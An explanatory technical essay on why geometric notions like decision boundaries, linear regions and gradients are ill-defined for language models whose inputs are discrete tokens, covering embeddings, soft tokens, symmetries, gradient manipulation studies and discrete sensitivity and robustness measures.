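# Why input-space geometry is ill-defined for language models with discrete token inputs

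## What a language model receives as input

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The network does arithmetic on real numbers, so the text must first be converted from symbols into numbers. Some research methods explain a neural network through the geometry of its input space. Some of these divide the space into regions in which the network behaves simply, while others treat the inputs as a smooth surface and measure distances along it. All of them assume that an input can change by a small amount. Whether a language model's input can do so depends on which stage of the conversion counts as the input.

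### From a sentence to the first layer

The example here is the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but its weights are public and later text models follow the same basic steps.

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed, finite list called the model's vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by byte pair encoding, a procedure that starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into new units. Since any text on a computer is a string of bytes, the tokenizer can handle all of it. Common words have their own tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. Salamone, in *gpt2 tokenization*, shows "chartreuse"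 split into "chart", "re" and "use". A space before a word can also change its token. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation of a widely used software version of the model, gives the numbers 15496 and 995 for "Hello world", and 18435 and 995 for the same words with a space in front.

Those numbers are token ids, which give each token's position in the vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2, and the tokenizer returns ten ids: 14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607. Both occurrences of "my" have the id 616. The ids are discrete labels. The model does not use the numerical closeness of 607 ("her") and 616 ("my"), and there is no token 611.5 halfway between them.

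The model then looks up each token id in the embedding table, a matrix with one row per token. That row is the token's embedding. In GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Because these are real numbers, they can make the input look continuous, but the lookup can return at most 50,257 different vectors.

Training gives these rows a good deal of structure. In Calvin University's demonstration, the tokens nearest to "aunt" include "niece", "grandmother" and "uncle", as ranked by dot product (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of two vectors, a rough measure of similarity). The demonstration also adds the embedding of "she" to that of "his" and subtracts that of "he"; the token with the highest dot product is then "her". The resulting vector is a list of 768 numbers like any embedding, but it is almost certainly an off-token vector, meaning that no token has exactly that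 embedding. These findings describe the table and don't show that every point in the space has a meaning, because the demonstration only looks up the nearest token and never feeds the resulting vector to the model.

The two occurrences of "my" still have identical vectors at this stage, so the model needs position information. GPT-2 keeps a second table with one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds the two. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the step as

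$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, WE the word embedding and PE the positional encoding. The shift is large enough to notice. Before it, the neighbours of "Alice" in the demonstration include "Wonderland" and "Ellen"; after it, the two spellings of "Alice" still come first, but debris such as "ignty" and "wcsstore" follows them. At any one position, however, the addition moves all 50,257 embeddings by the same amount and so leaves the distances among them as they were.

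Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. The vector that enters the first layer is then the plain token embedding. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights, works this way, according to a lecture from Oakland University.

Ten vectors of 768 numbers enter the first layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the original embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers contains an attention step, which combines information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which treats each position separately. These operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the ten vectors makes only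 a small change in the result. At the end, the model gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score.

The process becomes discrete again when the software picks one token and appends its id to the input. On the next round, the model looks up that id in the same table. So in ordinary use of a text-only model, every vector that reaches the position-adding step is a token's entry in that table, whether a person or the model wrote the text.

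### Two candidates for the input space

One candidate for "the input space" is the set of token sequences, meaning ordered lists of tokens. For GPT-2 this set is finite. A sequence of full length has 50,257 options at each of 1,024 positions, which makes

$$50{,}257^{1024} \approx 10^{4814}$$

sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and some different sequences spell the same text, but the model will process every one.

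The other candidate is embedding space, the continuous space in which the token embeddings lie, with one copy for each position. For a full-length input to GPT-2, it has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 dimensions. In the Hugging Face version, a user can supply either token ids or vectors of their choice, which bypass the embedding table. The model applies the same weights to those vectors whether or not they are token embeddings.

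Token sequences are extremely sparse in the continuous space of embedding sequences. Each position has at most 50,257 possible token embeddings in a space of 768 dimensions, while a cube in only 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners. There are far more full sequences, but they are also sparse because they lie in a space of 786,432 dimensions, where a cube has about $10^{236{,}740}$ corners.

Embedding space is also finite on a computer, which stores every number to a limited precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the number of bits as one of the parameters of a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and nearly all large language models. But at 32 bits per coordinate, a single position has about $10^{7398}$ possible bit patterns, and almost every storable vector has others extremely close to it. A continuous space is therefore a good approximation to the set of storable vectors, but not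 to the 50,257 scattered points that represent GPT-2's tokens.

Between the two candidates lies a third object, which many later experiments use. Elhage and colleagues write each token as a one-hot vector, in GPT-2's case a list of 50,257 numbers that are all zero except for a single one. Multiplying the embedding table by this list picks out the token's embedding, so the lookup is a linear map in disguise. Nothing in the multiplication requires a one-hot list. Let $q$ be any list of non-negative weights, one per token, that sum to one. The same map then gives

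$$W_E\,q = \sum_v q_v\, e_v ,$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The result is a mixture of token embeddings, which *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and related work call a soft token. The vector "his" plus "she" minus "he" does not count as one in that form, because one of its weights is negative.

The set of all such weight lists is the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the tokens, and the midpoint of a side gives a weight of one half to each of two tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary, it has 50,256 dimensions. A sequence needs one simplex per position, and the token sequences are exactly the corners of the product of these simplices, as *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) describes.

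The map from weights to vectors loses information. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) notes that the image of the simplex is the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For GPT-2, this maps a 50,256-dimensional simplex to a set of at most 768 dimensions. If every token in a mixture has some weight, the weights can shift in at least 49,488 independent directions without changing the resulting vector, so the vector does not determine which tokens went into it. A token's embedding can also lie inside the hull of the others, in which case a corner of the simplex does not map to a corner of the hull.

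The convex hull of the token embeddings is bounded, so it does not fill embedding space. Mixtures of only a few tokens occupy even less of the space. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) considers mixtures of the top 10 to 30 tokens, a common setting in practice, in models whose embeddings have many more dimensions than that. These mixtures form a union of low-dimensional pieces with zero volume, so adding a little random noise to one of them almost surely produces a vector outside the union. An experimenter who reports feeding a model "vectors between tokens" may have blended two embeddings or added noise to one, and these procedures produce vectors in different parts of the space.

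### The geometric vocabulary

Four terms carry most of the arguments about input geometry, and one very small network can illustrate them all. It has two real inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1,$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. The network answers "yes" when $f$ is zero or more and "no" otherwise.

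A *metric* is a rule that assigns a distance to any two points. The distance must be zero only when the points coincide, it must be the same in both directions, and going through a third point must never be shorter than going directly. Ordinary straight-line distance works for the small network. For example, the inputs (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart.

A *linear region* is a maximal connected set of points on which a piecewise-linear network computes one affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The example has four such regions, the quadrants of the plane. In the upper right quadrant $f$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and in the lower left it is −1 everywhere. The number of regions matters because a network with more of them can fit a curve more closely. In *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) fitted two networks to a sine curve, each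 with a single hidden layer, one of 50 neurons and the other of 500. The wider network divided the input interval into more pieces and followed the curve more closely.

A *decision boundary* is the set of points where the answer switches, so inputs with either answer lie arbitrarily close to each one. Here it is a bent line that comes in from the left at height $x_2 = 1$, runs diagonally from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and then drops straight down. With a metric, we can measure how far an input is from the boundary. For (1, 1), the distance is about 0.71.

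A *manifold* is a space that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension near every point. The decision boundary in the example is a one-dimensional manifold because it looks like a piece of line, bent or straight, near each of its points. The borders between the four regions do not form a manifold, because four arms meet at the origin and a crossing does not look like a piece of line. Much work on neural networks assumes a manifold hypothesis, which *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) states as the assumption that the data concentrate near a manifold of low curvature.

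Researchers developed these tools largely on networks with continuous inputs, such as images. Digital images are technically discrete too, typically with 256 brightness levels per colour at each pixel, but the levels are ordered, one step up is barely visible, and the points between two levels represent shades that a finer camera could have recorded. Replacing token 616 with token 617, by contrast, swaps one piece of text for another, and no finer tokenizer would produce a piece of text between them.

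Most of the geometric terms used to describe an input space become trivial or do not apply on the finite set of token sequences. Each sequence is an isolated point and therefore its own linear region, there are no decision boundaries, and the set is a manifold only in the technical sense of having dimension zero. A metric is still possible, but someone has to choose a distance between strings. In embedding space, linear regions, decision boundaries, manifolds and metrics all have their usual meanings, although a real transformer is not piecewise linear because of its attention step.

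Robinson and colleagues observe that the full embedding space is trivially a manifold because it is Euclidean, but that a transformer in a language model really acts only on the embedded tokens. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, agree that the set of valid embeddings is finite. But they point out that the transformer's formulas never use this restriction, and they study pretrained models on vectors that belong to no token.

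Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a transformer that accepts a string when its output probability is at least 1/2. This rule divides the finite set of strings up to a given length into accepted and rejected strings. In embedding space, the points with probability exactly 1/2 generally form a surface, and almost all of that surface consists of points that don't correspond to any text. One can measure a sentence's distance from the surface, but the result depends on the model's behaviour at vectors that are not token embeddings, which its behaviour on tokens does not determine.

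## What a finite set of inputs leaves undetermined

A complete record of a language model's behaviour would list every token sequence it accepts and the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The record would be extremely long but finite, and it would cover everything the model does in ordinary use. It would still determine very little about the geometry of embedding space, because infinitely many continuous functions match it exactly and can differ in their linear regions, decision boundaries and gradients.

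### Two networks that agree on every token

If no two tokens in a finite vocabulary share an embedding, the distances between their embeddings have a positive minimum. Each embedding is therefore the centre of a ball that contains no other token. A function is continuous at a point if all inputs close enough to that point give outputs as close as we like to the output there. The only input inside the ball is the centre itself, so every function on the tokens is continuous, even one whose values are chosen by coin toss.

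An extension is a function on the whole continuous space that agrees with the given function on the token embeddings. At least one continuous extension always exists. We can place a cone over each token, with the required value at its tip, and let it fall to zero before it reaches the neighbouring cones. Once we have one extension $F$, we have infinitely many. Write $\mathrm{dist}(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest token embedding. This is continuous, zero at every token and positive everywhere else, so

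$$F_c(x) = F(x) + c\,\mathrm{dist}(x)$$

is also an extension for every real number $c$. At any single off-token vector, we can give $F_c$ whatever value we like through the choice of $c$. The same argument works for token sequences, which are isolated points in a space with more dimensions.

A neural network is not an arbitrary continuous function, but even very small networks have this freedom. Put token A at 0 and token B at 1 on a line, and compare

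$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

$$g(x) = f(x) + 8\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac34\right)\right].$$

The bracket is a tent that starts at 1/4, peaks at 1/2 and ends at 3/4, so it contributes nothing at either token. Both networks output 0 at A and 1 at B. Between the tokens, $f(x)$ is simply $x$, whereas

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac14 \\ 9x - 2 & \tfrac14 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 6 - 7x & \tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac34 \\ x & \tfrac34 \le x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

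On this interval $f$ has one linear piece and $g$ has four. The two outer pieces of $g$ share a formula but count as separate linear regions because they do not touch. If an output of 2 or more means "yes", both networks classify both tokens as "no", and $f$ also classifies every point between them as "no". But $g$ reaches 2.5 at the midpoint and crosses the threshold at 4/9 and 4/7. No test on tokens would reveal these crossings. A factor larger than 8 makes the tent taller, and adding more tents gives as many regions and crossings as we like.

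The slope at a token is also undetermined. If we add $8[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac34) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac78)]$ to $f$ instead, the output at B is still 1, but the slope there is −7 instead of 1. This matters because many methods for explaining a network's decisions start from its gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input coordinate.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional space, and show that a smooth function on the surface has a smooth extension whose derivatives perpendicular to the surface can take any values. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes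 as a third input, which equal exactly 0.4 of income for every applicant. For real applicants, 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) is always zero, so the bank can add this term to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues show that, for a general classifier, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on the data surface but whose gradient matches a chosen target (suitably rescaled) to within a mean squared error of $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface and $D$ is the dimension of the input space. A finite set of tokens is a surface of dimension zero, so the error is zero and the outputs at those points don't constrain the gradient at all. They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface, which the data do determine. Isolated points have no direction along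 the surface, so this would remove the entire gradient.

### Changes of coordinates

In the example above the tokens stayed where they were and the function between them changed. We can also move the tokens. Suppose that a network's first layer is affine, so that it turns an embedding $x$ into $Wx + b$, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. If we replace every embedding $x$ by $Mx$ and the weights $W$ by $WM^{-1}$, then

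$$(WM^{-1})(Mx) + b = Wx + b,$$

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before.

Rescaling a coordinate of the token embeddings can change which tokens are nearest neighbours without changing the network's outputs. For example, three tokens might have embeddings A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so that A's nearest neighbour is B. If we multiply the first coordinate by 4 and divide the first layer's weights on that coordinate by 4, B moves to (4, 0) and C stays where it is, so A's nearest neighbour is now C. A neuron that computed $3x_1 + x_2$ now computes $\tfrac34 x_1 + x_2$ and still gives 0, 3 and 2 for the three tokens. We therefore cannot tell from the outputs which of the two arrangements the network uses.

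An invertible linear map of the embeddings keeps straight lines straight, so the number of linear regions stays the same, and a mixture of two tokens remains a mixture of the same two tokens in the same proportions. The map can change distances and angles, including the distance from a token to a decision boundary. It preserves a pullback metric, which measures a small input change by how much it moves the output, because the compensating weights cancel the stretching of the embeddings. But the pullback metric depends on the gradient, which the extension argument shows is not determined by a finite set of inputs.

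*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) examines this problem in older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn one set of vectors for words and another for contexts. The training objective depends only on the product of the two sets, so applying an invertible matrix to one and undoing it in the other gives an equally good solution. Researchers compared such embeddings by the cosine of the angle between word vectors, which most invertible matrices change. Carrington and colleagues' formula gives 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines at 300 dimensions without changing the objective. They warn that one embedding method may seem to outperform another largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

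One response is to allow only rotations. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) does this for a statistical model with learned embeddings because rotations preserve Euclidean geometry. This convention is sensible, but the predictions alone do not require it.

### What normalisation rules out in a transformer

The argument applies much less broadly in a real transformer, because the residual stream carries the embedding past the first layer and any change of coordinates has to reach every layer. Each layer must undo the matrix that changes the coordinates when it reads from the stream, and apply that matrix to whatever it writes back. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a hidden model's weights an outsider can recover from its outputs, shows that any invertible matrix works in a transformer without normalisation.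 No number of queries could therefore determine the output matrix of such a model exactly.

Nearly all large language models do normalise, however. Many use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before a layer reads it, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. A stretch like the one in the three-token example changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so undoing it after the division doesn't recover the original result. A rotation preserves every length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after, provided the learned scales are first moved into the next layer's weights. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that an RMSNorm transformer computes exactly the same function if we rotate the embedding table and make the matching change in every matrix that reads from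 or writes to the stream. The paper uses this freedom to compress models. After a well-chosen rotation, some coordinates matter so little that deleting them can remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance.

A common rescaling works too. If we multiply all embeddings by one positive number, along with everything that the layers write, RMSNorm divides the number out again. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and for an exact match that constant has to change as well.)

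Rotations preserve distances, and a common rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither can change any token's nearest neighbour. The three-token trick therefore fails here, and relative distances in an RMSNorm transformer are less arbitrary than the simple affine case suggests. Among linear changes applied to the whole stream, these are the only ones that multiply every vector's length by the same factor, as the normalisation requires. Other kinds of change may exist. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) catalogues many symmetries of a transformer block and leaves the full list to future work. The number of dimensions isn't fixed either, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to copy a model into a wider residual stream without changing what it computes.

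GPT-2 and many other models instead use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then normalises as RMSNorm does. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the subtraction singles out one direction, the vector whose coordinates are all ones. General rotations therefore no longer work without some rewriting. However, adding any multiple of that vector to the input leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, which restores some of the lost freedom.

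Suppose, then, that every layer reads the residual stream only through LayerNorm, and that the model has a separate matrix for its output scores. Take the embedding of one token and add a constant $a$ to all of its coordinates. The stream at that token's position now carries the extra $a$ through the whole network. Each LayerNorm removes it before anything can react to it, including the last one before the output, so no output changes. Yet in 4,096 dimensions the embedding has moved by

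$$\sqrt{4096}\;a = 64a.$$

Unlike a rotation, this shift can apply to one token and leave the others alone, so it can change which tokens are neighbours.

GPT-2 does not meet the second condition, because it uses one table both for its inputs and for its output scores. To meet it, someone would have to copy the table and change only the input copy. Adding 0.15 to each of a token's 768 input coordinates would then move the token by about 4.2. Robinson and colleagues found that the arrangement of GPT-2's tokens around "$" changes character at distances of 3.8 and 4.0, so a shift that does not affect the model's output can be as large as the structure they measured. An analyst can remove this particular ambiguity by subtracting each embedding's mean, as Ashkboos and colleagues do when they convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. But distances measured before and after that step can differ, and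 the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set.

### Three meanings of "ill-defined"

Someone who calls the input geometry of a language model ill-defined may be making any of three complaints, and they call for different answers.

One possible complaint is that the geometric object does not exist. If the inputs are token sequences, a claim such as "the decision boundary passes close to this prompt" refers to nothing until someone specifies a larger space that contains the boundary.

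*Many objects may instead fit the behaviour*. If we accept embedding space as the setting, $f$ and $g$ fit every observation on tokens equally well.

The worry may instead be that *one object exists but gives no information about real inputs*. If we know that the network is $g$, its "yes" interval between 4/9 and 4/7 is a definite set, but no text maps to a point in it.

The best reply to all of this is that a trained model's weights determine an output for every vector. They therefore select one extension, and nobody who has them needs to guess between $f$ and $g$. Much current work relies on this. For example, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) calculates from a model's output weights how its whole final representation space divides into cells, one for each token. One can also reply that training may favour simple functions. $f$ needs one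 neuron, while $g$ needs four, some with large weights, which common training methods penalise. A training run that saw only A and B might well end up with something like $f$.

The first part of the reply successfully answers the complaint that no object exists. However, the object it provides is in embedding space, and anyone making a claim about it has to specify that.

Knowing the weights largely resolves the problem that many functions fit the same finite set of inputs, because the weights make a network's regions and boundaries as definite as those of any other network. The problem remains for anyone who has only the outputs, as with most commercial models. It also limits what the geometry can explain, since when two networks agree on all text, any difference between their regions has no effect on how they treat text. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) describes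 conditions under which two models with the same output probabilities must have final representations that differ only by a linear map. A linear map can still rearrange distances, as the three tokens in the plane show.

Comparing models can partly test whether training settles on one geometry. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and checked how well the results correlated between models of the same family. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, although the models differ in width. The exceptions were three Llama 3 models with separate input and output tables, for which only the output tables agreed with the rest of the family. Where one table does both jobs, its output role may determine the shared geometry. However,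 Lee and colleagues also measured how each token's ten nearest neighbours combine to reconstruct it, and on this measure Llama 3's input embeddings broadly agreed too. Training does seem to push models towards similar arrangements, but less reliably for the inputs than for the outputs. These comparisons only cover the positions of tokens, and two models with identical tables could still compute very different functions between those positions.

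The worry about relevance is the hardest to answer from the weights alone, because it applies even if the extension is unique. If a model's output changed almost linearly from one token to another, the slope at the first token would predict the effect of swapping in the second, and both tokens are real inputs. HotFlip relies on this approximation when it uses the gradient at the current tokens to guess which replacement would change the model's answer. Running the model on the new text then shows whether the guess was right. Geometry between tokens is relevant to the extent that its predictions pass such checks, and how often they do depends on the model and the method.

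### Why pixels are different

Digital images are discrete too, so every step of the extension argument also applies to image classifiers. Researchers still use geometric methods on them with little concern. Images differ from token inputs in how far apart the points are compared with how fast the function can change.

If we replace the two tokens in the example on the line with 256 pixel levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the hidden "yes" interval of $g$ contains 32 of them, so a test on valid inputs would find it at once. A function that matches $f$ on all the levels would need a slope of at least 765 to hide a crossing of the threshold between two neighbouring levels near the middle. With only the tokens at 0 and 1, a slope of 3 is enough. If we assume that a network is not extraordinarily steep, we can therefore fill the gaps between pixel levels with little error, but the same assumption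 barely constrains the network between two tokens.

Rounding a brightness value to the nearest level changes it by at most 1/510 of the full range, but rounding the midpoint between tokens A and B to the nearest token moves it by half the distance between them. The result is either the text with A or the text with B.

Pixel rounding can sometimes matter, however. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and small errors in all of them can add up to a straight-line distance of 0.76. This affects adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats pixels as continuous, searches for the smallest alteration that works, and then rounds. According to the paper, rounding will "slightly degrade" the result. It rarely matters for an attack that changes pixels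 by 10%, but it cannot be ignored for much smaller changes. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found a larger effect when they tested 20 published attack tools. Rounding to valid images lowered the success rate of 14 of them, in some cases from 100% to as little as 10%.

These attacks look for points just across a decision boundary, where rounding should do the most damage. They show that treating inputs as continuous can mislead even for images when a conclusion depends on very small distances. With tokens, two different valid inputs are never that close together, so the problem is not limited to conclusions of this kind.

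### Nearly equal predictions, different gradients

The networks $f$ and $g$ are toys, but Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) came close to doing the same to a working language model in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They first trained versions of BERT, an early transformer from Google, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained a second, smaller transformer to output the same value for every possible answer, so that it would not affect any decision, and to have a very large gradient at a place they chose, either the first word of the text or the stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Finally, they merged the two networks layer by layer and added their outputs.

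The merged model's predictions matched the original's for 99% of the film reviews and 98% of the sentence pairs. But the gradient method picked the first word as the most important one in 99.5% of cases for the merged review classifier, up from 8.3% for the original. Wang and colleagues also tried HotFlip on a merged model with misleading gradients on stop words. HotFlip replaced those words to little effect, and they judged it nearly useless for analysing that model. The gradient at a token no longer predicted the effect of a swap, even though the model's answers on ordinary text had hardly changed.

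One method, Integrated Gradients, was mostly unaffected. It adds up the slopes along a straight path from a reference vector, here all zeros, to the actual input. In the merged review classifier, it ranked the first word highest in 2.8% of cases, compared with 2.2% before merging. The toy example suggests why. Between A and B, the slopes of $f$ and of $g$ both add up to exactly 1, because the total depends only on the two endpoints and the tent's rising and falling slopes cancel. With several tokens, the endpoints fix the total but not how it is divided among the tokens, so the protection is partial. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases.

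The experiment only approximates the extension argument. The predictions matched on nearly all test examples rather than on every possible token sequence, and the merged model was larger than the original. The misleading gradients also took deliberate effort to produce. When Wang and colleagues tried in preliminary tests to train them directly into a single model, its accuracy dropped noticeably. This fits the view that a fixed-size network trained on a real task has less freedom between its data points than the mathematics alone allows.

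Proofs of this kind establish that a function like $g$ exists, and Wang and colleagues show that an engineer can deliberately build something similar, but neither result shows how often ordinary training produces one. Marro and colleagues report that pretrained models respond in meaningful ways to vectors between two tokens, and they call this "non-trivial and non-predictable" because such inputs hardly ever occur in training. A model trained on continuous inputs would at least have training data in such regions. For an ordinary text model, the only way to find out whether it resembles $f$ or $g$ between two tokens is to run it on the vectors in between.

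## Distances and neighbourhoods on token sequences

The difficulties described so far come from vectors that correspond to no text. A geometry defined directly on token sequences excludes those vectors, so every point in it is an input the model can receive. Several such geometries exist, but each keeps only some of the properties of a continuous space, and they differ in which sequences are close.

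### Counting changed tokens

The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. It satisfies all the requirements for a metric. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, a neighbour at distance one has any of the 50,256 other tokens at any one of 20 positions, which makes

$$20 \times 50{,}256 = 1{,}005{,}120$$

neighbours. At distance two there are 190 pairs of positions to choose from, and

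$$190 \times 50{,}256^2 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{11}$$

neighbours. A computer that ran the model on 1,000 prompts per second would need about 17 minutes for distance one and 15 years for distance two.

Hamming distance cannot compare sequences of different lengths. Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) can, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Allowing insertions roughly doubles the number of nearest neighbours, to about 2.06 million for the same prompt.

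Neighbourhoods, boundaries and counting all still make sense for token sequences. If a model answers "yes" or "no", its decision boundary is the set of pairs of neighbouring sequences that get different answers. Both sequences in each pair are valid inputs, so anyone who can run the model can check them.

Token sequences have no notion of direction, because after we replace "aunt" with "uncle", we cannot go half as far or take the same step again. Angles are undefined too, since an angle compares two directions. Convexity relies on there being one straight segment between two points, but if two prompts differ at all 20 positions, 1,048,576 sequences lie on shortest paths between them, and most are a jumble of the two texts. Dimension is also uninformative. Every 20-token sequence has the same number of neighbours at any given distance, so the space looks the same from every point and any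 interesting structure has to come from the model. Nearly all sequences are also far apart, with 99.96% of 20-token sequences differing from a given one at every position.

Sentences separated by a small edit distance can have opposite meanings. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one word. "Pedestrians can cross without danger" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence but shares no words with it. Edit distance suits questions about typing errors or attackers limited to altering a few characters, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model treats statements with similar meanings alike.

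### Sensitivity as a substitute for slope

The discrete counterpart of a gradient is sensitivity, the number of neighbours at which the output changes. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study it for strings of $n$ bits, where each position has only one alternative value. They define

$$s(x,f) = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\right|^2,$$

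where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. If $f$ only outputs −1 or 1, every flip that changes the output adds exactly 1 to the total.

The majority function on three bits has sensitivity 2 at the string 110, because flipping either 1 changes the output and flipping the 0 does not. At 111 its sensitivity is 0, because no single flip changes the output. Six of the eight strings have sensitivity 2 and two have sensitivity 0, so the average is 1.5. The parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones is even, changes with every flip, so its average is 3. A function that copies the first bit has an average of 1. As the string length $n$ increases, the average grows like $n$ for parity and like $\sqrt n$ for majority, but stays at 1 for the function that copies the first bit.

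Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be brittle, meaning that tiny random changes to its weights substantially alter its answers. They also trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Brittleness grew with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the less sensitive functions they tested.

In one of their experiments, they took random yes/no functions on 10-bit strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and let each transformer fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. Where the data left the model free, training therefore favoured smoother completions, much as one might hope it would favour $f$ over $g$ between two tokens. Unlike the points between tokens, however, the held-out strings are valid inputs. *Language Models, Graph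 Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also describes sensitivity as an analogue of smoothness, and cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that links low sensitivity to greater robustness beyond yes/no functions.

The theorem concerns transformers that read a whole bit string at once and produce a single output, in the limit of very long inputs. Sensitivity also depends on how the model does the task. If a transformer outputs the running parity after each bit, each step has bounded sensitivity and the brittleness largely disappears.

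For a language model, the analyst has to decide how large a shift in the output probabilities counts as a change, which prompts to average over, and whether to count replacements that turn the prompt into gibberish. The analyst can then estimate an average with little compute from a random sample of neighbours, but the sample can easily miss rare failures. If 100 of the 1,005,120 neighbours change the answer, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time.

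### Guarantees within a number of edits

Someone defending a classifier against an attacker cares about those rare failures and wants a guarantee that no text within $k$ edits of the original changes the answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that is much faster than trying every such text.

The robustness guarantee relies on a Lipschitz constant $G$, an upper limit on how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes. If the correct class leads a rival by 2.7 and $G$ is 1, two edits cannot put the rival ahead. In general, the guaranteed radius against a rival is the lead divided by $G$, rounded down, and the overall guaranteed radius is the smallest of these across all rival classes.

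To find $G$, Abad Rocamora and colleagues need a distance that also works inside the network, where the sequences consist of real vectors. In the distance they use, replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. On one-hot vectors, with a suitable choice of norm, this equals edit distance. They then bound how much each layer can stretch the distance and multiply the bounds. Ordinary training produces a value of $G$ far too large to be useful, so they divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps the product at 1 or below. The resulting guarantee applies to strings and covers insertions and deletions, which a box in embedding space cannot cover because it has a fixed number of positions.

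On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the best classifier was right 74.80% of the time. LipsLev certified that 38.80% of the texts would be correctly classified after any one-character edit, and 13.93% after any two. Trying every one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.07% of the texts were always correctly classified after one edit, so LipsLev missed more than a third of these. But LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 for the exhaustive search, which was too slow to run for two edits.

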